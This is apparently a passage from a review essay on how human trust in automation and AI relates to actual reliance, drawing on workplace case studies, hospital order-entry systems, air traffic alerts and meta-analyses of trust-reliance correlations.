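Account officers at another bank resisted a system that gave them complete profiles of their customers' profitability because they felt it left less room for creative decisions. These cases fit Dietvorst and colleagues' finding that people accept an algorithm more readily when they can adjust its forecasts, as does the signallers' willingness to leave a system running when they could overrule it at any moment.

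Workers who could not refuse a system found other ways to regain control. Bill collectors at a chain of stores had once managed their own accounts, but a new computer system assigned them accounts at random and refilled the queue no matter how fast they worked. Some entered work they had not done. Managers saw high productivity figures, but monthly revenue did not match them. A researcher who counted entries in the system would have classed these collectors as heavy users.

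Zuboff also describes a data analyst who repeated the computer's calculations by hand, which made a report take almost twice as long. Errors and loss of control are harder to separate as reasons for her distrust. The system sometimes corrupted or lost her data, but she distrusted it even when it ran smoothly, and said she did not really know the data unless she could get her hands on it.

In the paper mills that Zuboff studied later, operators who had judged the pulp by sight and touch had to monitor it on a screen. One worker compared the change to driving at night with the lights off while someone else pressed the accelerator. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Computer transformations in the world of workers*, a review of her 1988 book, some operators had to depend on a computer they didn't trust. Others came to rely on it so completely that they could not recognise a problem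 on the factory floor unless it appeared on the screen.

The same change produced both distrust and over-reliance. Prior experience may explain some of the difference. Lee and See report Zuboff's finding that operators who had already worked with computers trusted and accepted them more.

Managers can make refusal worse by how they react to it. Burton-Jones, in *What Have we Learned from the Smart Machine?*, identifies a cycle in Zuboff's book in which managers limit workers' discretion, workers withdraw because they feel they have none, and managers take the withdrawal as a reason for tighter control. A survey taken during this cycle would show negative attitudes and low use, but the attitudes would partly result from how managers had introduced the system.

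Zuboff relied on interviews and observation, so it is difficult to tell how common these reactions were or whether workers gave their real reasons. She mentions other motives, including the low status of typing and the fear of becoming dispensable. An analyst worried about losing their job may prefer to talk about professional judgment. She also did not test whether the bank's program would have improved the analysts' decisions, and their refusal to use it counts as disuse only if it would have.

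### The ordering system at Cedars-Sinai

The best-known case of doctors rejecting a computer system was at Cedars-Sinai Medical Center in Los Angeles. In October 2002 the hospital introduced a system, built in-house, that doctors had to use to order drugs and tests. It was meant to prevent medical errors and warn of dangerous drug interactions. According to Digital Health's *Cedars-Sinai Suspends Use of New Clinical IT System* (2003), doctors complained that it endangered patients and took too much work, and the hospital suspended it in January 2003.

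Doctors complained that prescriptions that had once taken seconds now took minutes, according to the Los Angeles Business Journal's *Doctors Making Transition Into Paperless World*. If an order takes two minutes instead of ten seconds, a doctor who writes 30 orders a day loses 55 minutes. Under the technology acceptance model, a system that adds this much work will seem less useful as well as harder to use.

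Loss of control may also have contributed. The Hospitalist's *Blessing or Curse?* lists inadequate training and intrusive queries about doctors' decisions among the possible causes. Contemporary OB/GYN's *When designing EMRs, don't leave docs out of loop* adds that the designers had consulted only a few of the 2,000 doctors who would use the system. These causes overlap, because a query that interrupts a prescription takes time and also challenges the doctor's judgment.

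The hospital's own review found problems with both clinical and administrative workflows, according to eWeek's *CPOE Failure Offers Lessons* (2004). This finding supports the doctors' complaints about how the system fitted their work, but it does not show whether the system harmed patients or whether doctors would have accepted a faster version that questioned their decisions just as often.

Concern about safety was reasonable. The Los Angeles Times article *Computer Failure Jams County-USC* reports that a new computer system at County-USC, another Los Angeles hospital, locked up and delayed urgent laboratory tests by up to three hours. If the Cedars-Sinai system did slow down care or cause mistakes, rejecting it was not disuse.

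A general dislike of computers is a weaker explanation, because staff elsewhere had similar fears and still accepted ordering systems. *Lessons learned from implementation of computerized provider order entry* reports interviews at five community hospitals, where people recalled anxiety beforehand and doctors worried most about extra work. Yet nobody said they wanted to go back to paper. Leaders had won staff over by stressing patient safety. But these hospitals had kept their systems, so the comparison may understate the importance of initial fears.

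People may also value a system they find unpleasant to use. Staff in an intensive care unit generally believed that electronic ordering improved safety, according to *Healthcare workers' experience when using an electronic medical order entry*. But six months after the system was introduced, doctors rated its user-friendliness at 3.9 on average, while other staff rated it at 6.4. Doctors were also less satisfied with it overall. One likely reason is that doctors had to enter the orders, while much of the benefit went to the people who read them.

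Cedars-Sinai also differs from most experiments because its doctors acted together, rather than each deciding alone whether to follow an aid. In a hospital, a few influential opponents may persuade colleagues who would otherwise have put up with the system, and a protest can end its use for everyone, including those who liked it.

### Accidents blamed on trust

Accident reports provide the most dramatic examples of over-reliance. Lee and See cite the grounding of the Royal Majesty and an Airbus crash in which the pilots trusted the autopilot and did not take manual control even as it crashed the aircraft.

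In both cases, the crew's trust is inferred from what they failed to do. The officers and pilots had not filled in a questionnaire beforehand, so people who already know the outcome have to reconstruct their attitudes. This reasoning can easily become circular, with the crew's failure to intervene taken as evidence of trust and then explained by that trust.

A pilot may fail to intervene without having an unusually high opinion of automation. The pilot may be confused about which mode the autopilot is in, and Hutchins and colleagues note that investigators have blamed such confusion for several accidents. The pilot may also notice the danger but need a few seconds to work out what to do.

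Accidents alone would not show that trust was dangerous, even if investigators could measure a crew's trust perfectly. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 crews trust their navigation system, 100 are wary of it, and every crew has a 1% chance of an accident. Trusting crews would have about nine of the ten accidents. An investigator who read only the accident reports would find trust in nearly all of them, even though it had no effect on the risk.

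To find out whether trust raises the risk, researchers would also need to study crews who trusted their systems and arrived safely, but few people write reports about uneventful voyages. Similarly, if workers reject a system that would have failed, nobody may ever learn that they were right.

Accident reports are still useful for showing what can happen. The Royal Majesty accident shows that experienced officers can miss a failed navigation system, but not how often they do or whether a more sceptical crew would have done better.

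### Frequent false alerts

People often blame false alarms when professionals ignore warnings, and call this the "cry wolf" effect. *Nexus of Quality Use of Medicines, Pharmacists’ Activities, and the Emergency Department*, a review of research on emergency care, reports that hospital ordering systems can interrupt staff with so many repeated warnings that staff overlook or override them.

Air traffic control provides a good test because radar records include alerts that were not followed by an incident. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, examined 497 alerts at five US control facilities. These alerts warn controllers that two aircraft may come too close to each other. The researchers checked whether each alert was true, whether an aircraft changed course, how quickly the controller responded, and whether the aircraft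 did come too close.

Of the 497 alerts, 47% were false. Controllers at facilities with more false alerts were no more likely to ignore true ones or respond to them late, and their aircraft were no more likely to come too close to each other. The study compared only five facilities, so it could have missed a modest effect.

A controller could have a low opinion of the alerts and still respond to every true one, perhaps because controllers often acted before the alert sounded. They were already watching the aircraft on radar, so they could judge each alert against what they saw and did not have to rely on the system's track record.

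People with less time to check for themselves may react differently. In the experiment reported in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect*, student pilots had to keep a simulated aircraft steady while watching for nearby traffic. As false alerts became more common, the pilots complied with them less but flew better. Ignoring a poor alarm let them concentrate on flying, so it may have been a sensible compromise.

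The cry-wolf effect may also depend on how alerts sound. *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms* (2024) examined a control centre for West African airspace that recorded 315 conflict alerts in 11 months, or about one a day. According to the study, controllers may start to disregard alerts when false ones are frequent and sound the same as other alarms. Controllers who have learned to distrust one alarm could then miss a reliable one that sounds the same.

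## Reviews that pool studies: how closely trust tracks behaviour

The relationship between trust and reliance varies widely across individual studies. Trust correlated .71 with use in Muir and Moray's pasteurisation plant study and .24 with reliance among dermatologists in Küper and colleagues' study. In Lee and Moray's juice plant study, people used the automation more as their trust fell.

In *The relationship of trust and dependence*, Patton and Wickens (2024) reviewed correlations between trust and observed behaviour, which they call dependence. The average correlation across people was quite low, so people who trusted automation more did not necessarily rely on it more.

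Patton (2023) gives detailed figures from an earlier version of the review in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*. These may differ somewhat from the published figures. Patton found 14 articles that measured both trust and behaviour. The correlations between trust and reliance ranged from -.23 to .71 and averaged .15, so trust accounted for only about 2% of the variation in reliance. By the formula used earlier, a person with above-median trust would have about a 55% chance of above-median reliance.

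The wide range is partly due to small samples. The highest correlation, .71, comes from six people, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about -.24 to .97. Another experiment by Muir and Moray, also with six people, found a correlation of -.16. The lowest correlation, -.23, comes from the 18 people in the juice plant study.

The average is also less reliable than the number of articles suggests. Patton lists 25 correlations between trust and reliance, but some articles contribute several that seem to come from the same people. A 2020 article by Chien and colleagues supplies about half of the total sample. Weighting the listed correlations by sample size gives an average of about .16, or .10 without that article. Another possible problem, which Patton notes, is that one article gave a figure for a significant correlation but not for a non-significant one, which may have skewed the average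 slightly. The relation is weak in all these calculations.

### Rising together without correlating

Patton and Wickens looked separately at experiments that varied how reliable the automation was. Greater reliability increased both trust and reliance, but trust ratings rose twice as fast as reliance. The earlier version of the review covers six such studies. In one of them, the researchers changed only how reliable people thought the automation was, and trust and reliance still rose.

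Trust and reliance can both rise when a system improves, even if they are unrelated across people. Suppose four operators use an aid that is right 60% of the time, and its designers then improve it to 90%. The operators rate their trust from 0 to 100.

| Operator | Trust in the 60% aid | Advice followed | Trust in the 90% aid | Advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 40 | 50% | 70 | 65% |
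| Ben | 40 | 70% | 70 | 85% |
| Carla | 60 | 50% | 90 | 65% |
| Dan | 60 | 70% | 90 | 85% |

When the aid becomes more reliable, everyone's trust rises by 30 points and everyone follows 15 percentage points more of its advice. But at either level of reliability, the correlation between people's trust and their reliance is zero. Carla trusts the aid more than Ben does but follows less of its advice, perhaps because she is confident in her own judgment and Ben is too busy to check it.

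Combining all eight pairs of figures would give a correlation of .50, but this would reflect the difference between the two aids, not a tendency for more trusting people to rely more on a given aid. Surveys can produce strong correlations in the same way when respondents have different systems in mind.

Real people probably don't behave exactly like the four people in the example. Patton cites three studies in which trust helped explain statistically why people relied more on more reliable automation. For this to happen, trust must predict reliance among people whose automation is equally reliable, and in the example it doesn't. The studies therefore suggest that trust contributes to reliance, but they measured trust instead of assigning it, so something else may have affected both trust and reliance.

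Changes in one person's trust may be more informative than differences between people. Srinivasan and Thomason noted that earlier researchers had found no relation between propensity to trust and reliance, but in their own tests, people's most recent trust ratings predicted what they did next. Lee and Moray's equation also described changes in use over time well, even though trust and use were negatively correlated across the people in their plant.

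### Why the correlations are low

Measurement error weakens correlations. The expected correlation between two sets of scores is the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the product of their reliabilities. Reliability here means how consistently a measure ranks people, not how often a machine is right. If a trust questionnaire has a reliability of .8 and a measure of behaviour has a reliability of .5, a true correlation of .24 will appear as about .15. Both measures would need a reliability of only about .3 for a true correlation of .5 to appear as .15, so an observed correlation of .15 is more likely to reflect a modest relation than a strong one.

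Low variation has a similar effect. Only one of the 21 railway signallers Balfe and colleagues observed chose not to use automated route setting, so the researchers could have learned little from any questionnaire about who used it. Laboratory experiments can also reduce variation in trust, because every participant sees the same machine and reads the same description.

Some questionnaires are also too general. Patton accepted any trust questionnaire, whether about machines in general or the system people were using. Kopka and colleagues found that general questions predicted reliance on health advice less well than specific ones.

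In *Trustworthy FinAInce* (2026), a study of AI financial advice, people who trusted AI more in general were more willing to rely on the advice (coefficient .227). The coefficient fell to .053 when the analysis accounted for how people judged the particular advice. General trust may still matter, because it may lead people to judge the advice more favourably. The study measured intended reliance, and actual behaviour would probably be harder to predict.

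If general attitudes affect reliance only through trust in a particular system, the correlation between attitudes and reliance could be as low as .03. That figure is the product of two correlations: the .23 Drzakowski found between general trust in machines and initial trust in a luggage detector, and Patton's average of .15 between trust and reliance.

Trust can correlate weakly with reliance even when it strongly affects reliance, because self-confidence matters too. Suppose people's reliance on a system is exactly proportional to their trust in it minus their self-confidence, and that trust and self-confidence vary equally from person to person. If the two are uncorrelated, trust will correlate .71 with reliance. If they correlate .8, perhaps because some people give high ratings to everything, the correlation between trust and reliance drops to .32.

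Patton's own experiments support looking at trust and self-confidence together. In a simulated warehouse, people used automation more when their trust in it was high relative to their self-confidence. Making the task harder did not change how much they used it, but it did not change their self-confidence either. In a second experiment, people detected hostile ships at four levels of difficulty, and their use of automation differed between the easiest and hardest levels. In a third, perceived workload also influenced people's use of automation.

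A heavy workload can lead people to rely on a system they doubt, though the evidence is mixed. Patton found only a few experiments that varied workload and measured both trust and behaviour. In one by Karpinsky and colleagues, people trusted the automation less when they were busier, but also spent less time looking at the task it was handling. In another, by Zhang and Yang, busier people also spent less time looking at the automated task, but their trust didn't change. People may have checked less because they had other things to do.

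People may also rely on a source because it is convenient. In interviews for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students said they trusted AI less than human experts but relied on it more, because it was always available and they could use it privately. A student may doubt an AI model's mathematics but still ask it to avoid admitting confusion to a professor. These are self-reports, but they show why people who come to trust an expert more may still not ask the expert for help.

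### Trust and monitoring

Trust may be more closely related to how much people monitor automation than to whether they use it. Patton averaged three correlations between trust and how much people looked at the automation and got -.31, meaning that people who trusted it more tended to look at it less. This correlation is about twice as strong as the average for reliance, and Patton suggests that eye movements may be the best behavioural measure of trust.

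But the three correlations come from only two studies, with 35 and six people. Patton left out a fourth correlation, a positive one (.35), because people in that study had to click to see extra information. Asking for information takes more effort than glancing at a display, so the two arguably should be treated separately. Including the fourth correlation would have weakened the average to -.14.

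Sato, Inman and colleagues (2023) pooled three experiments in *A Meta-Analytic Approach to Investigating the Relationship Between Human-Automation Trust and Attention* and found a similar relation. People who had more trust in the automation's performance looked at it less often. Trust in how the automation worked or in its purpose was not related to how often they looked. People may need to believe that a system performs well before they feel able to look away, and trusting its designers' intentions may not be enough.

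These results are relevant to complacency, but monitoring a system less is not always a mistake. If the system rarely fails, checking it less may leave more time for other tasks. To identify complacency, researchers would also need to know how often people missed failures they should have caught.

### A stronger link in a fact-checking experiment

Some individual studies have found that people's ratings predict their behaviour much better. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) had 208 crowd workers each assess eight claims with help from an AI model. People saw the model's verdict and how certain it was, and some also received an explanation. They could open the two documents the model had used.

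Participants then chose either "Use AI Prediction" or "Do more research". Those who reported more trust in the system chose its prediction more often, with a correlation of .43. With 208 people, the 95% interval runs from about .31 to .53, well above Patton's average.

The question people were asked probably helps explain the strong correlation. The researchers had planned to ask whether each claim was true or false, but when they tried this, people often read the documents and ignored the AI. They instead asked people whether they would use the AI's prediction, which is much more like asking whether they trust the system.

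The questionnaire also overlapped with the measure of behaviour, because several of its questions are about how willing people are to rely on the system. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, which reports the same experiment, calls the ratings "subjective reliance" instead of trust.

Averaging several decisions also raises the correlation. If any two decisions by the same person correlated at .2, a questionnaire that correlated .43 with the average of eight decisions would correlate only about .23 with a single one. But this can't explain the whole difference from the older studies, because Muir and Moray, and Lee and Moray, also observed people over many decisions.

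*Personalized to Persuade* (2026), a similar experiment with a more difficult comparison, found a weaker relation between trust and reliance. Between 38% and 44% of participants changed a decision from approval to rejection after talking with an AI. Trust in the AI's competence predicted reliance on it with a coefficient of .209, and the other kinds of trust did not predict it significantly. Participants' prior position was a much stronger predictor, at .479. Someone may trust an AI adviser but still disagree with it because they already have a firm opinion.

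### What makes people trust a system

Other reviews have pooled studies of what produces trust. Hancock, Billings and colleagues (2011) wrote one, *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Influencing the Development of Human-Robot Trust*, for the US Army, which wanted soldiers to work effectively with robots. They describe an armed robot that the military deployed in Iraq in 2007 but never used in the field because soldiers did not trust it to work properly in dangerous situations. Soldiers in a bomb disposal unit, by contrast, named their robot "Sgt. Talon" and gave it promotions.

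Hancock and colleagues (2011) pooled 69 correlations from 10 papers and 47 experimental effects from 11 studies. They grouped the possible causes of trust by whether they related to the robot, the person or the environment. *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Influencing the Development of Trust in Automation* (Schaefer and colleagues, 2016) extended this work to automation in general, pooling 63 correlations from 16 studies and 164 experimental effects from 30.

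The table compares the results. The experimental effects are differences in trust between groups, measured in standard deviations.

| Possible cause of trust | Robots: correlation | Robots: experimental effect | Automation: correlation | Automation: experimental effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The machine | .24 | 0.67 | .41 | 0.53 |
| The machine's performance alone | .34 | 0.71 | not given | not given |
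| The person | .09 | -0.02 | .16 | 0.49 |
| The environment | .11 | 0.47 | not given | not given |

A robot's performance mattered much more for trust than the characteristics of the person using it. The 95% interval for the correlation with trust was .25 to .43 for performance and zero to .19 for personal characteristics. An experimental effect of 0.71 means that a person with the better-performing robot would report more trust than a person with the worse one about 69% of the time.

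There is less experimental evidence for this difference. Only two robot experiments tested performance, and only two tested personal characteristics. Hancock and colleagues report effects of 0.01 and -0.88 for the two experiments on personal characteristics, which would average -0.02 only if the first had nearly all the weight. One of these figures may be a misprint.

Personal characteristics had a larger role in the 2016 results. They still correlated with trust much less than the machine's characteristics did, but in experiments the two had almost equal effects, 0.49 and 0.53. Stable traits are hard to assign at random, so the experiments may have tested personal characteristics such as training or experience, which differ from those in the correlational studies.

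Neither review isolates the effect of a person's attitude toward automation. Hancock and colleagues group attitudes toward robots with other personal characteristics, including age, expertise, workload, self-confidence and propensity to trust. These can affect trust in opposite directions. For example, self-confident people may trust a robot less, while people who generally trust machines may trust it more. The average effect could therefore be near zero even if individual characteristics matter.

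The comparison also depends on how much each cause varies. A researcher can compare a robot that always works with one that constantly fails, but usually has to accept whatever attitudes participants already have. If ten students all have similar views of automation, differences in attitude will explain little of the variation in their trust, even if a very hostile person would react differently. The reviews show what produced trust in the studies they pooled, but their ranking of causes may not hold elsewhere.

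Because these reviews concern trust itself, they do not measure how much each cause of trust changes behaviour. Pooled surveys do not measure observed behaviour either. Samaniego Cho and colleagues, for example, linked trust and attitudes to the intention to use AI. Reliability can affect reliance by raising trust, but an operator may also keep a reliable machine running simply because they have no reason to intervene.

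### When trust falls more than reliance

People's trust can also fall without a matching fall in reliance. Fike, Wang and Bashir (2026) found this pattern in *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk*, their review of six studies of AI advice. Patton and Wickens found that when automation improved, people's trust ratings rose more than their reliance.

Two experiments suggest that trust in AI may often fall more than reliance on it, but they cannot show how common this is. The main evidence is a 2024 experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues, which exposed people to AI errors. Participants' trust in the AI fell, but their reliance fell less, and they continued to follow some bad advice. In another of the six studies, describing a situation as risky reduced people's stated trust in AI more than their actual reliance on it. The other four did not directly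 test how behaviour changed after an error.

It is also hard to define a "matching" change in trust and reliance. Suppose trust falls from 80 to 60 on a 100-point scale while the share of advice people follow falls from 80% to 70%. Trust fell by twice as many points, but nobody knows whether one point of trust should equal one percentage point of reliance. The same problem affects the finding that trust rises twice as fast when reliability improves.

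It can also be reasonable to keep relying on a system after losing some trust in it. If someone is right 65% of the time alone and lowers their estimate of an AI's accuracy from 90% to 75%, they may still do best to follow it. If their estimate drops to 60%, following their own judgment becomes better on average. A small loss of trust that takes the estimate below 65% may therefore change behaviour more than a large loss that leaves it above 65%. Correlations can understate a relation of this kind because they measure how closely two things follow a straight line.

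### What a low correlation rules out

A correlation of .15 is strong evidence against treating trust and reliance as interchangeable. Patton lists several studies in which researchers did so by using people's reliance as a measure of their trust.

Using an ordinary trust questionnaire to identify who will rely heavily on a system would work little better than picking people at random.

But the low correlation does not rule out that changing trust affects behaviour. Raising everyone's trust may increase reliance even if the most trusting people don't rely the most. In the face-matching experiment by Kokje and colleagues, people followed an algorithm more when the researchers described it as more accurate.

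The review also doesn't settle whether trusting people are more likely to accept wrong advice, because it counts how often people use automation or agree with it, regardless of whether it is right. Suppose two people each follow 80 of 100 recommendations from a system that is right 80 times. The first follows all 80 right recommendations and never over-relies, while the second follows 64 right ones and 16 of the 20 wrong ones. Trust could be related to this difference in over-reliance even if it were unrelated to overall reliance.

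Trust may also matter when people have no choice about using a system. Patton points out that a busy operator who must depend on automation they distrust may feel more stress and keep checking it, which leaves less attention for other tasks. Another operator may use the same automation just as much but trust it and find the work easier, a difference that would not show in records of how long each left it switched on.
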